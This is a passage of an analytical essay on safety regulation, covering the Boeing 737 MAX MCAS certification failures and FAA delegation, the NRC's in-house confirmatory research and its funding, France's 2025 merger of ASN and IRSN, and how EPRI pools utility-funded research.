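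The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic fitted a reconditioned sensor to the aircraft, and on the next flight its false readings set off MCAS. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use the switches. They landed safely, but the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know what had worked. MCAS activated more than 20 times on their flight.

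This account comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. The Lion Air captain had flown 737s for more than 5,100 hours and his first officer for more than 4,200, although the airline had a reputation for hiring inexperienced pilots. Maintenance probably played a part, and the FAA later revoked the certificate of the company that had rebuilt the sensor. But Boeing should have expected some of these sensors to fail, because they sit on the outside of the aircraft, where birds and ground equipment often damage them.

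Boeing had already built a more cautious version of MCAS for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker. That version used at least two sensors, could move the stabiliser only once per activation, had limited power, and switched off if the pilot pulled back on the controls.

### How the safety assessment went wrong

A manufacturer has to work out what would happen if each system on an aircraft failed and rate the result as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A worse rating requires more protection in the design. The House committee's staff quote FAA guidance, written for smaller aeroplanes, that the failure of a single part should never cause a catastrophe.

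The rating for MCAS depended largely on how quickly pilots would respond if the software activated when it should not. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots who felt heavy forces on the controls would immediately adjust the stabiliser to relieve them. In simulator tests, pilots typically reacted in about four seconds. But in November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic", because by then it was impossible to stop the aircraft gaining speed. Boeing recorded this in an internal document in 2015 and kept it there through six updates. Boeing still did not rate an unwanted activation as hazardous enough to require a second sensor.

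After the crashes, the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with members from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. In the panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), its chair accepted that the standard assumptions about pilots had worked well for decades, but questioned whether they still suited highly automated aircraft, in which one fault can set off several alarms. On the Lion Air flight, the bad sensor also triggered the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall, and produced false airspeed and altitude readings.

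Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The Indonesian accident investigators pointed out that a crew who did not know about MCAS might mistake it for the speed trim system, an older function that moves the same stabiliser more slowly. Boeing's rating therefore depended on pilots dealing promptly with a fault in a system the company had chosen not to tell them about.

Boeing then made MCAS more powerful. In the original design, it worked only at high speed, in conditions that airline flights do not normally meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the hazard assessment had not kept up with these changes, and that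 nobody had identified how they might add to the crew's workload.

Some Boeing engineers asked the right questions. In December 2015 an engineer in Boeing's ODA unit, whose members were then called the FAA's authorised representatives, asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. In June 2016 an adviser to the representatives asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down at once. The next day another engineer asked whether the repeated activations that had troubled a test pilot were a safety issue. A colleague thought not, except that a pilot who kept fighting the software could end up with the aircraft badly out of trim, which later happened in both crashes.

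### What Boeing told the FAA

In 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to an email about the meeting, if they emphasised that it was new, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They decided to call it an addition to speed trim outside the company and MCAS inside it, and to make their presentation to EASA match the outside description. One of the authorised representatives approved the plan. Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid extra training, because it wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to move to the MAX without simulator sessions.

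Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. It told the committee that its employees had repeatedly named the system to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had called it new. The committee's staff accept that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS, some of which described it as new, but say Boeing played down its importance. Boeing's description of MCAS as part of the speed trim system was technically correct, but a busy reviewer would have had little reason to look closely at a small extension of something familiar.

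The FAA also missed the increase in the software's power. On 30 March 2016, two senior managers on the MAX programme approved the redesign. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot emailed an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the manual and training material. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not determine whether the pilot knew about it.

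According to Courthouse News, the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that FAA flight-test staff had heard about the changes, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft had not. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight*, reported on a later audit by the same office, which found that those engineers understood the system only after the Lion Air crash. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) puts more of the blame on Boeing, which did not submit certification documents on the modifications. Both failures mattered, because updated documents would have reached the engineers even if their flight-test colleagues never spoke to them.

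Boeing never gave the FAA the ten-second simulator result, which no rule specifically required it to share. A drug company, by contrast, must include reports on all its studies in an application to the FDA. The FAA could have asked for similar tests only if it had known enough about MCAS to think of asking.

The FAA normally handles unusual design features by writing an "issue paper" that sets out the problem and how to resolve it. It wrote 88 issue papers on the MAX, but none on MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought an issue paper on MCAS would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the hinged surface that pilots use to raise or lower the nose.

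### Was delegation the cause?

The FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016, an increase from 32 to 87 per cent, according to a timeline by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020). The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites these figures. The *Official Report* (2020) of the Department of Transportation Special Committee, a panel of aviation experts appointed by the Secretary of Transportation, gives a slightly different starting figure of 35 out of 93. The panel explained that the balance changed as the FAA's confidence in the design and in Boeing evolved.

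Neither count measures how important each plan was. For MCAS, the crucial documents were two safety analyses, one of the stabiliser and one of the flight control computer. The FAA originally retained approval of both. In December 2016 it accepted the stabiliser analysis and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the flight control computer analysis because some information needed correcting, and let Boeing approve the corrected version. It certified the aircraft two months later.

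Considerable evidence supports critics of delegation. In a Boeing survey in November 2016, 39 per cent of the authorised representatives reported "undue pressure". The Department of Transportation OIG concluded in 2021 that the structure of Boeing's ODA unit did not give its members enough independence. World of Aviation quotes the auditors' finding that some engineers had worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA. The representative who approved the 2013 plan, which would reduce FAA scrutiny, was supposed to act for the FAA. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that Boeing agreed in February 2021 to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases that included allegations of pressure on unit members. The FAA also collected $5.4 million because Boeing had not met its obligations under a 2015 settlement.

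But taking the work away from Boeing's unit might not have prevented the crashes. The FAA was still responsible for approving both safety analyses when Boeing redesigned MCAS, and for about nine months afterwards, yet its engineers did not notice how much the system had changed. After the Lion Air crash, an FAA review concluded that an independent reviewer could not have assessed the safety analysis properly from the document alone. A government laboratory or an outside contractor would have had the same trouble.

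The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found that the FAA office supervising Boeing was probably short of staff, and that some of its engineers had limited experience of key technical aspects of the MAX. It concluded that, with adequate FAA oversight, the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety". The FAA's own review had also failed earlier, with Boeing's 787, which regulators grounded in 2013 after two battery fires. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's assessment had not considered the worst effects of such a fire, and that the FAA had missed the omission in its review.

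Commercial pressure can also affect work that the regulator does itself. According to HSToday, the FAA made the compliance findings itself when it recertified the MAX after the crashes. But Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The original certification had relied on a faulty assumption about those reaction times.

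On balance, the missing information and the FAA's limited expertise explain the failure better than delegation alone does, but delegation made both problems worse. House investigators found several cases in which authorised representatives had not passed safety concerns to the FAA because nothing required them to. The person who asked about the single sensor in December 2015 was acting partly on the FAA's behalf, but the question stayed inside Boeing. An FAA engineer with the same doubt would at least have raised it inside the FAA. A duty to report such doubts, and protection for those who do, would therefore have been more useful than moving the same paperwork to another office.

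### Following the rules

After the Lion Air crash, a draft FAA review of how Boeing had certified MCAS found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no breach of the regulations. The Inspector General's 2021 audit also concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. If so, the process was defective, and an independent certifier who followed it might have approved the same aircraft.

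Part of the problem was the "changed product rule", which limits the review of a derivative aircraft to its changed parts and whatever they affect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had applied the rule correctly, but that the rule did not adequately cover how multiple changes might affect one another or how pilots would cope with them.

The special committee asked almost everyone it interviewed whether certifying the MAX as a new type would have made it safer. The experts consistently said no, because the extra work would have gone into parts that had not changed. Their answer deserves some weight, but many of them worked for the FAA or the industry, and the committee described its approach as "collaborative, not investigatory". The committee still recommended more attention to how changes interact with the rest of an aircraft.

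### Foreign regulators and the accident record

Foreign regulators had also accepted the MAX. Its first airline was Malaysian, and both aircraft that crashed were flying for foreign airlines. This is only weak evidence against the idea that an unusually lax American system was solely to blame, because authorities abroad usually build on the work of the manufacturer's home regulator, so most of them had not examined the design from scratch. Boeing had also planned to give the Europeans the same description of MCAS as the FAA. After the second crash, foreign authorities acted separately, and the FAA was the last to ground the MAX.

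The system that approved the MAX also had an excellent safety record. Elwell cited the long decline in American accident risk, and the chair of the Joint Authorities Technical Review cited a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights.

The MAX had a far higher rate of fatal crashes than the worldwide average. At the worldwide rate, two fatal crashes would be expected in five or six million flights. The MAX had two in 22 months of service, with fewer than 400 aircraft by the end. Even if 400 had been in service from the first day, each would have had to fly about 19 times a day to reach five million flights. The worldwide record mostly reflects designs with years of service, whose early faults engineers have had time to correct, so it is a poor guide to how well certification deals with a new automatic system.

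### The reforms

The FAA completed its recertification of the 737 MAX on 18 November 2020. In its summary of the review, the FAA (2022) treated MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and how much control it had over the stabiliser as separate safety issues. Boeing changed MCAS to use both sensors.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Airliner manufacturers must now give the FAA the design details and failure modes of any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew. For critical design features, the FAA may not delegate compliance findings or the review of a safety assessment until it has checked the underlying assumptions about how people will behave. These provisions address the MCAS failure quite directly. The law also allowed heavier penalties for pressuring ODA unit members.

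It also required an outside review of Boeing's safety culture. According to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office*, the agency appointed the panel in January 2023, including members from NASA, labour unions, airlines and other manufacturers. The panel's report, published on 26 February 2024, described a disconnect on safety between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company. The panel thought that a reorganisation of the ODA unit had reduced but not removed the opportunities for retaliation against its members, especially in decisions about pay and layoffs.

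On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a two-month-old MAX 9 operated by Alaska Airlines shortly after take-off. The fault was in how Boeing had built that one aircraft, so the new rules on design assessments would not have caught it. The Department of Transportation OIG (2024) examined the FAA's oversight of Boeing's factories after the accident and found weaknesses there as well.

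The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. It returned part of that task starting 29 September 2025, with Boeing and the agency issuing certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). In July 2026 the FAA reported that production quality findings over eight months had been similar whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates, and it returned the task in full on 20 July.

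Regulators rarely compare delegated work with their own so directly. The result is mildly reassuring about final inspections, though Boeing's inspectors knew the FAA was watching and might have been less careful otherwise. It also provides little evidence about design approval, where the failure over MCAS occurred.

The approval of the MAX-7 on 3 August 2026 is a better test of the reforms to design approval, because the FAA was directly involved in the critical work. Before approving the aircraft, the FAA required changes to the flight-control software and crew alerts. It also required a redesigned engine anti-ice system, because the old one could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. The review took almost a decade. However, the MAX-7 is still a derivative of the 1967 aircraft, and two of the 14 recommendations in the Inspector General's 2021 audit are still open,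 including one to update the changed product rule.

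## What does a nuclear regulator gain from running its own research?

The FAA knew too little about MCAS to ask Boeing the right questions. The NRC is better placed to question a reactor's designers, because it has had its own research office since it opened in 1975. The office develops computer models of accidents and pays for experiments to test them. Much of its work is confirmatory research, in which a regulator uses experiments and calculations to check an applicant's safety claims for itself.

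### Why Congress created the office

From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a federal agency, had to encourage companies to build nuclear power plants and make sure the plants were safe. The AEC division that developed new reactors also controlled most of the safety research until the agency separated the two in 1973.

The worst accident that designers planned for was a break in one of the large pipes that carry cooling water through the core. Emergency systems would then pump in more water. In 1970 and 1971 engineers in Idaho tested this on a small model, and most of the emergency water escaped through the break without reaching the core. The model was crude, so the result did not show that a real reactor would behave the same way, but nobody had done a large test that could show otherwise.

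The AEC issued interim standards for emergency cooling in 1971 and held public hearings on them from January 1972 until the summer of 1973. The Union of Concerned Scientists, then a small group of critics, took part and could cross-examine witnesses. Several scientists from the AEC's laboratories testified that they doubted the calculations behind the standards. The AEC tightened the standards at the end of 1973, but the hearings had shown that it had been overruling its own safety researchers.

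The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. Reactor development and the laboratories went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The NRC took over licensing, along with research for what its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* calls "confirmatory assessment". Applicants still had to show that their plants were safe, and the NRC's new research office was there to check their safety claims.

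The research office has unusual legal protection. Section 205 of the Act established it, so the NRC cannot abolish it without new legislation, according to *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction*, a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The NRC's commissioners appoint the office's director. But the law leaves them wide discretion over what the office studies and does not guarantee it a budget.

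### Checking a vendor's calculation

A reactor's fuel consists of uranium oxide pellets inside thin tubes of zirconium alloy, called cladding. If a large pipe breaks, the pressure collapses, the water flashes into steam and the chain reaction stops. The fuel still gives off heat from radioactive decay, about 7 per cent of full power at first and about 1 per cent a few hours later. In a large reactor that normally produces 3,400 megawatts of heat, that is roughly 240 megawatts falling to 34. A simplified equation for the temperature of the cladding is:

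C · dT/dt = Q_fuel + Q_ox − h · A · (T − T_c)

Here T is the temperature of the cladding, C its heat capacity and A its surface area. Q_fuel is the heat arriving from the pellets, Q_ox is the heat released when zirconium reacts with steam, and T_c is the temperature of the coolant. h measures how well the coolant carries heat away, and it drops sharply when the surface dries out. Q_ox rises steeply with temperature, so above a certain point the reaction helps to heat the metal. The metal also turns brittle and may shatter when cold water returns. The federal rules in the eCFR therefore cap the calculated cladding temperature at 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 Celsius) and limit oxidation to 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness.

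The vendor does this calculation first. Its computer code divides the plant into many small volumes and calculates how water, steam and heat move between them over time. Since 1988 the NRC has let vendors use realistic models that allow for uncertainty, instead of the pessimistic assumptions it previously required. In one common method, the vendor runs the code 59 times with uncertain inputs drawn at random and reports the hottest result. The chance that all 59 runs fall below the 95th percentile of possible results is 0.95 to the power of 59, or about 5 per cent, so the vendor can be 95 per cent confident that its hottest run is at least as hot as 95 per cent of the results the code could give.

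However, this covers only errors in the inputs. If the code is wrong about how much water reaches the core, all 59 runs will be wrong in the same way. The NRC can look for this kind of error by simulating the same accident at the same plant with its own code, TRACE.

Suppose the vendor reports a peak temperature of 2,000 degrees. If the NRC's own model gives 1,900, its reviewers are somewhat reassured. If it gives 2,300, at least one of the models is wrong, and it may well be the NRC's. The staff then compare the two models until they find the assumption behind the difference, and ask the vendor to justify its version. The NRC does not need to do this for every application, because staff who have built such a model will read other vendors' reports more critically.

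### What LOFT found

The NRC's code is useful only if it predicts what real reactors do, so engineers test it against experiments. The most ambitious was the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a working reactor in Idaho that produced about 50 megawatts of heat and was built so that researchers could drain its coolant on purpose. The AEC began the project in the 1960s, but researchers did not run the first coolant-loss test with a nuclear core until December 1978.

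In the first two tests of a large break, in 1978 and 1979, the cladding peaked below 1,200 degrees Fahrenheit, far below the legal limit and lower than the codes had predicted. This was mainly because water still moving through the core in the first seconds cooled the fuel rods, an effect that licensing calculations left out as a precaution. The emergency water then reached and covered the core.

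LOFT's fuel rods were less than half as long as those in a commercial reactor, and some engineers suspected that the temperature sensors attached to the outside of the rods helped to cool them. The tests therefore did not prove that every plant had the same margin. But they were much better evidence than the Idaho model of 1971, and they gave the code writers data from a real core.

The research of this period also helped the industry by supporting the 1988 change to realistic calculations, which later allowed some plants to run at higher power. A vendor could in principle have run similar tests, but the critics who had distrusted the AEC would have had little reason to believe favorable results from a vendor.

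LOFT also shows the limits of regulators' research. According to the National Academies' *Sponsors of Commercial Nuclear Research and Development*, a survey from the mid-1980s, it was the most expensive item in the NRC's programme for a decade. Although the NRC had its own laboratories and budget, that programme concentrated on large pipe breaks, much the same accident that worried the vendors. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which began with a small leak, the NRC moved its money towards more complicated accidents, including core melts.

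Research can also show that a rule is wrong without getting it changed. The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed new limits because researchers had found further ways in which cladding turns brittle. For example, cladding absorbs hydrogen during normal operation, and this can make it brittle with less oxidation than the 17 per cent limit allows. The old limits were still in force in July 2026.

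The industry also objects to those limits. The NRC (2025) published a notice on a petition to replace both with a limit on the share of fuel rods that rupture, set at 1 per cent after a small break and 10 per cent after a large one. The agency rejected the petition, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Says No to Nuclear Cooling Rule Changes, Keeps Status Quo* (2025).

The licensing overhaul that the NRC proposed in July 2026 could loosen the temperature limit in another way. According to Patel, the agency would let applicants propose alternatives based on risk or performance, without asking for an exemption, rather than rewrite each of its fixed numerical limits on temperature, pressure, dose and other quantities. If the NRC adopts this, 2,200 degrees could remain in the rules while some plants follow a different standard. The agency was aiming for a final rule around the end of 2026 or early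 in 2027.

### What the research costs and who pays

The NRC spent $52 million on research in 1975, $209 million in 1981 and about $109 million in 1986, according to the National Academies. Consumer prices roughly doubled between 1975 and 1986, so the 1986 budget could buy about as much as the 1975 budget. In each of those three years, 83 to 86 per cent of the contract money went to national laboratories. The Idaho laboratory received about 40 per cent in 1975 and 39 per cent in 1981, mostly because of the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) reactor. Its share fell below 18 per cent after the NRC stopped funding LOFT, although an international group paid for further tests until 1985. To absorb the cuts, the NRC also cancelled all its research on advanced reactors.

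The NRC's latest budget gives no total for research, but its research lines add up to $66.2 million and 163 staff for 2026, down from 191 staff in the 2025 budget. For 2027 the NRC requested $54.8 million and 141 staff, which would cut research funding by 17 per cent, twice the rate for the agency as a whole. After inflation, the 2026 figure is less than a tenth of what the NRC spent on research in 1981. This comparison is rough, but it probably understates the decline, because the recent figures include salaries and the older ones mainly cover contracts.

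Some decline was reasonable, since the NRC no longer needs to build another test reactor like LOFT and today's codes are based on decades of experiments. But the agency says it is cutting research on advanced reactors, including the development of computer models, partly to move resources into licensing. It expects to review seven construction permits for such reactors in 2027. Most of the old experiments concerned water-cooled reactors, so the existing codes are least reliable for designs that use other coolants.

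The industry pays for most of this research. The NRC planned to recover $756 million of its $892 million budget for 2027 from fees, and the annual fees that every licensee pays fund its research on operating reactors. But the companies do not choose the projects or hold the results. The first of Nejstgaard's drug studies suggested that industry funding without industry control might avoid most bias.

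The main weakness of the arrangement is that Congress still decides how much the NRC may spend. A few years of low funding can break up a team that took decades to assemble, and the people who wrote a computer code may be the only ones who know where it fails.

### Borrowed laboratories and vendors' data

The NRC also depends on laboratories that work for the Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's job of developing reactors. In 1986 the department planned to spend $182 million on civilian nuclear research, at least 70 per cent of it on advanced reactors. A laboratory may therefore check a design for the NRC while other staff help develop a similar one for the department, a larger customer. The budget figures give no evidence that this has ever changed a result, but it is a weaker version of the conflict that Congress meant to end in 1974. The NRC has few alternatives. Universities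 received less than 3 per cent of its research contracts in 1986, and private firms, many of which also work for the industry, received about 10 per cent.

Reactor vendors hold much of the data. In the 1980s the National Academies committee could not accurately estimate what they spent on safety research because the information was proprietary, so it guessed tens of millions of dollars a year. The NRC can demand the data behind an application, but the vendor has usually decided which tests to run and measured the properties of its own fuel. If those measurements are wrong, the results from the NRC's code will be wrong too.

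The codes are not wholly independent of each other. Westinghouse and Framatome, two of the main vendors, developed some of their accident codes from programs that national laboratories had written for the government. Everybody can use public research, which is one of its benefits, but two codes developed from the same program may share a mistake. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between either code and a new experiment.

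Sharing the cost of experiments gives a regulator data it could not afford alone. Callan, the NRC's senior staff official, reported in *Plan for Increased Cooperative Research with Industry and Other Federal Agencies* (1997) that the agency was putting about $7 million a year into joint programmes that cost more than $50 million in all, some of them with EPRI. In one, the partners melted two tons of reactor material to see whether water poured on top would cool it. Each contributed about $1 million, and Callan thought the tests would probably not have happened otherwise. But the regulator has to agree on the experiment with its partners, and it may not find partners to study a hazard that interests no one else.

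### The French model

France used to keep its nuclear safety research separate from its regulator. The Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN) made the decisions, and a public institute called IRSN did research and advised ASN. In 2024 IRSN gave ASN 399 pieces of work, including 179 formal expert opinions, according to ASNR (2025), the body that replaced them both. A law of 21 May 2024 merged the two from 1 January 2025. The merger combined 1,600 IRSN employees and 500 ASN officials, according to a record of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

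The new authority had 325 inspectors, 100 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, and a 2025 budget of €380 million. The budget covers inspection and much other work as well as research, so it is not comparable with the NRC's research spending.

The CGT trade union's *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l'IRSN* argued against the merger on the grounds that whoever makes a decision should not control the risk assessment that precedes it. When IRSN was separate, anyone could see when the regulator had not followed the experts' advice. Inside one organisation, a manager can settle such a disagreement before anyone outside hears of it. The merger affected the jobs of some union members, but the AEC's history gives some support to the union's argument.

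ASNR (2026) replies that in-house expertise and access to science are the basis of its technical autonomy. This is a fair point, since inspectors and researchers who work together can probably share knowledge more easily. The two arguments concern different kinds of independence. The old French system kept the experts independent of the regulator, whereas the merger is supposed to make the regulator less dependent on outside experts.

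Which argument proves right may depend on how the authority handles publication. By the end of its first year, it had settled how it would publish expert opinions and had recruited a scientific director (ASNR, 2026). If it publishes those opinions in full, readers can still compare them with its decisions. The authority still depends on politicians for money after the merger. OPECST, the French parliament's science and technology office, wanted to know how it was coping without a national budget for 2025.

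France has moved closer to the American model, in which the research office is part of the regulator. The union's worry also applies to the NRC, because its commissioners set the research office's priorities and are under orders to license reactors faster.

### The NRC since 2025

Those orders came in Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It told the NRC to reorganise and speed up licensing. The reorganisation that followed in 2026 was the agency's largest since 1987, according to Morgan Lewis. It created an Office of Advanced Reactors, which the NRC's *Changes Ahead* says will focus on new technologies, and reduced the number of offices that do other work.

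The research office survived and, according to the NRC's *Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research*, will continue to serve the whole agency, with a "right-sized" programme that draws on related work by other federal agencies, such as the Department of Energy's laboratories. Staff training is also moving into the office, which the agency says will make it larger. But training is not research, so the office could grow while its research shrinks, as the 2027 request suggests.

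The NRC can save money by drawing on the Energy Department's work, and the department's laboratories may know more about a new design than anyone else in government. The October 2026 rule lets applicants draw on that work too, by using data from government demonstration reactors. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants who do so must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. The data may be good, but the Energy Department wants its demonstrations to succeed, and the NRC needs enough expertise of its own to notice an important difference that the applicant has missed.

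The July 2026 proposal would also change how the NRC deals with computer models. At present a company often needs approval before it replaces a method of safety analysis with a newer one. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) explains that companies could make such changes themselves if they adopt an acceptable programme for validating their models and measuring the models' uncertainty. The NRC would then review the programme instead of each model, much as the FAA judges engineers because it cannot check every part of an aircraft. This might work well, since better models would come into use sooner. But judging whether a company validates its models properly takes people who have done such validation themselves, and the NRC would expect to find them in its research office.

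The office has also lost an outside reviewer. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) used to review the NRC's research every three years, and its last review, in March 2025, covered 11 projects in depth, according to the NRC. The executive order told the agency to reduce the committee's work to the legal minimum. ACRS's *Summary Report* (2025) records that from then on the committee would not review safety research, or carry out reviews it had proposed itself, unless the commissioners told it to. The November 2026 rule narrowing the committee's role therefore mostly confirms a change already under way.

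Senior experts could reasonably be spared routine work such as licence renewals, and the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the November rule. That reasoning doesn't extend to research, because a committee that can ask why nobody is studying a hazard might have questioned the NRC's early focus on large pipe breaks.

The committee also has less time for the work it keeps. For the reactor that TerraPower plans to build at Kemmerer in Wyoming, it compressed seven planned meetings into three to fit the licensing schedule. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which cross-examined the AEC's witnesses in 1972, told the July 2025 meeting that the public relied on the committee as "the last bulwark to independent reactor safety reviews". He also objected that the committee would now discuss draft safety rules with NRC staff in private, after 50 years of doing so in public. A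 year later, in its letter on the licensing overhaul, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), ACRS acknowledged that it had benefited from several closed sessions with the staff.

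## How does the Electric Power Research Institute pool research for an industry?

While the NRC has been cutting its research, the companies that run reactors have kept up their own programme through EPRI, a collaborative research body that pools money from many firms in an industry to do research they can all use. EPRI spent $184 million on its nuclear work in 2025, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements*. That is nearly three times what the NRC budgeted for research in 2026.

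Most of EPRI's members buy and run power stations but do not design reactors. EPRI is therefore neither a manufacturer testing its own product nor a regulator checking a manufacturer's claims. The nearest equivalent in medicine would be a fund through which hospitals or insurers paid for drug trials.

### A private alternative to a tax

For most of their history, American power companies left research to the firms that sold them equipment. Lee and Loftness (1987), in *Managing Electrotechnology Innovation in the USA*, explain why this suited the utilities. State regulators scrutinized any research a utility paid for directly, because the cost went into electricity prices. If a manufacturer did the research and recovered the cost in the price of a turbine, the utility had less to justify to regulators.

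In the 1960s a price-fixing case and cheaper foreign equipment made manufacturers more careful about what they spent, and they found that some research mattered mainly to their customers. Utilities, for example, needed to know how to build high-voltage lines, but this knowledge was of little use to the companies that made high-voltage equipment. This account comes from Loftness, who had run EPRI's Washington office, so it is partly the institute's own explanation of why the industry needed EPRI. It is still plausible, because it explains why research that everyone agreed was useful had no obvious sponsor.

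Proposals for an industry laboratory went back to 1954, and in 1963 the chairman of the Federal Power Commission urged the utilities to organise their research. They responded with a modest joint fund, the Electric Research Council, which was spending $7 million to $10 million a year by the early 1970s.

On 9 November 1965, a fault on one transmission line spread until 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada lost power, some for 13 hours, according to EPRI Journal's *An Enduring Mission* (2022). Senators Warren Magnuson and Ernest Hollings later proposed a federal agency to do the electricity industry's research, funded by a tax on each kilowatt-hour.

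EPRI Journal's *Perceptions of EPRI* (1978) gives the fullest account of what happened next, based on interviews with at least a dozen of the people involved. Shearon Harris, who led the utilities' trade association, first went to the state commissioners who approve electricity prices. In autumn 1971 their national association endorsed an industry research programme, which made it easier for utilities to recover the cost from customers. In March 1972 Harris and Charles Luce, the head of Consolidated Edison, asked Magnuson's committee for time and got a year. Harris promised that if the industry failed, he would return and support the tax himself.

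The utilities created EPRI that April. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had built up a reactor company and then run the engineering school at the University of California, Los Angeles, became its first employee on 1 January 1973. When he appeared before the Senate a few weeks later, EPRI had no letterhead, and some critics thought it was a sham.

A history on EPRI's website says that Starr "answered the call from Congress" but doesn't mention the threatened tax. The omission matters because each company in a voluntary research pool does best if the others pay. Harris recalled that very few utility executives had seen the value of a coordinated long-term effort, and that they wanted to know how soon a million dollars would produce something their own customers would notice. Eighteen years of argument had produced only a small fund, but the industry created EPRI after a year under threat of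 a tax. The case is good evidence that an industry can organise its own research when the government is about to do it instead, but it gives little reason to think an industry will do so unprompted.

### Who pays and who decides

Membership is voluntary. According to the National Academies, a utility's contribution in the 1980s depended on how much power it produced, so large companies paid most of the cost. EPRI (1981) reported 650 sponsors, which together owned about 70 per cent of the country's generating capacity. The owners of the other 30 per cent paid nothing into the general programme.

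Members' fees now supply less than half of EPRI's revenue. In 2025 EPRI received $244 million from membership and $262 million in what it calls supplemental revenue, which covers payments for particular projects and $67 million in government grants and contracts. The source of the money affects who sets the agenda, because members jointly plan the programme that ordinary fees fund, while a company that pays for a particular project gets the work it asked for.

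People from member companies held up to 36 of the 40 seats on EPRI's board during 2025. Below the board, committees of utility managers review the research. In 1981, about 450 of these advisers reviewed the programme's details and priorities. *Industry self-regulation*, a 1985 EPRI conference paper, describes them as reviewing every project.

These committees advise EPRI's staff, who manage the projects. Under the old Electric Research Council, utility employees had managed projects part-time. Starr made them advisers instead, and he later counted the new structure among EPRI's best achievements because he thought research was useless unless it reached the engineers who ran the plants.

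The advisers' influence soon changed what EPRI did. Harris had told the Senate that the new institute would take on long-range, risky work that no manufacturer could afford, so Starr expected a few large projects and a staff of about 300. But the utilities, which paid for EPRI, brought him their current problems, such as the scrubbers that remove pollutants from chimney gases, on which they had already spent $400 million. By early 1978 the staff had reached nearly 420, and by 1981 EPRI acknowledged that its emphasis had shifted "in a major way" towards nearer-term questions. The utilities' requests were enough to cause this shift without anyone having to suppress results.

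EPRI's founders recognised part of this problem and set up an Advisory Council of 25 people from outside the industry's committees, including seven state utility commissioners, to comment on whether the programme served the public. The Council could only advise, and EPRI did not expect its members to agree with one another.

EPRI contracted most of its research to outside organisations. It said in 1981 that this gave it access to expertise and laboratories across the country, let it change direction easily, and got the results to companies that might turn them into products. Industrial firms received 78.9 per cent of the nuclear division's contract money in 1985, universities 4.8 per cent, and government bodies, including the national laboratories, 10.5 per cent. The NRC, by contrast, sent more than four fifths to the national laboratories.

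Starr also wanted equipment vendors to take part in EPRI's projects and share the cost, without making a profit on them. A vendor may therefore help study the weaknesses of its own equipment. This makes sensible use of the vendor's tacit knowledge, and unlike in an ordinary manufacturer's study, the customers help choose the research question and receive the results.

### What buyers want to know

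A company that buys a reactor depends on it for decades, so it has a strong reason to find out what is wrong with it. Lee and Loftness give an example from steam turbines. The turbine and generator made up only about 10 per cent of the cost of a power station, but when they failed the whole station stopped earning money. General Electric concentrated on reliability and Westinghouse on cost, and General Electric held about two thirds of the market for a long time.

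In their second, less comforting example, two manufacturers designed circuit breakers to different standards when utilities began building 500-kilovolt lines. One designed its breaker so that a surge on closing was very unlikely to cause an electrical flashover. The other accepted a somewhat higher surge and built a cheaper breaker. A flashover did little damage because the breaker would open and close again within a second, so the utilities would not pay extra for the stricter design. Its manufacturer eventually left the business.

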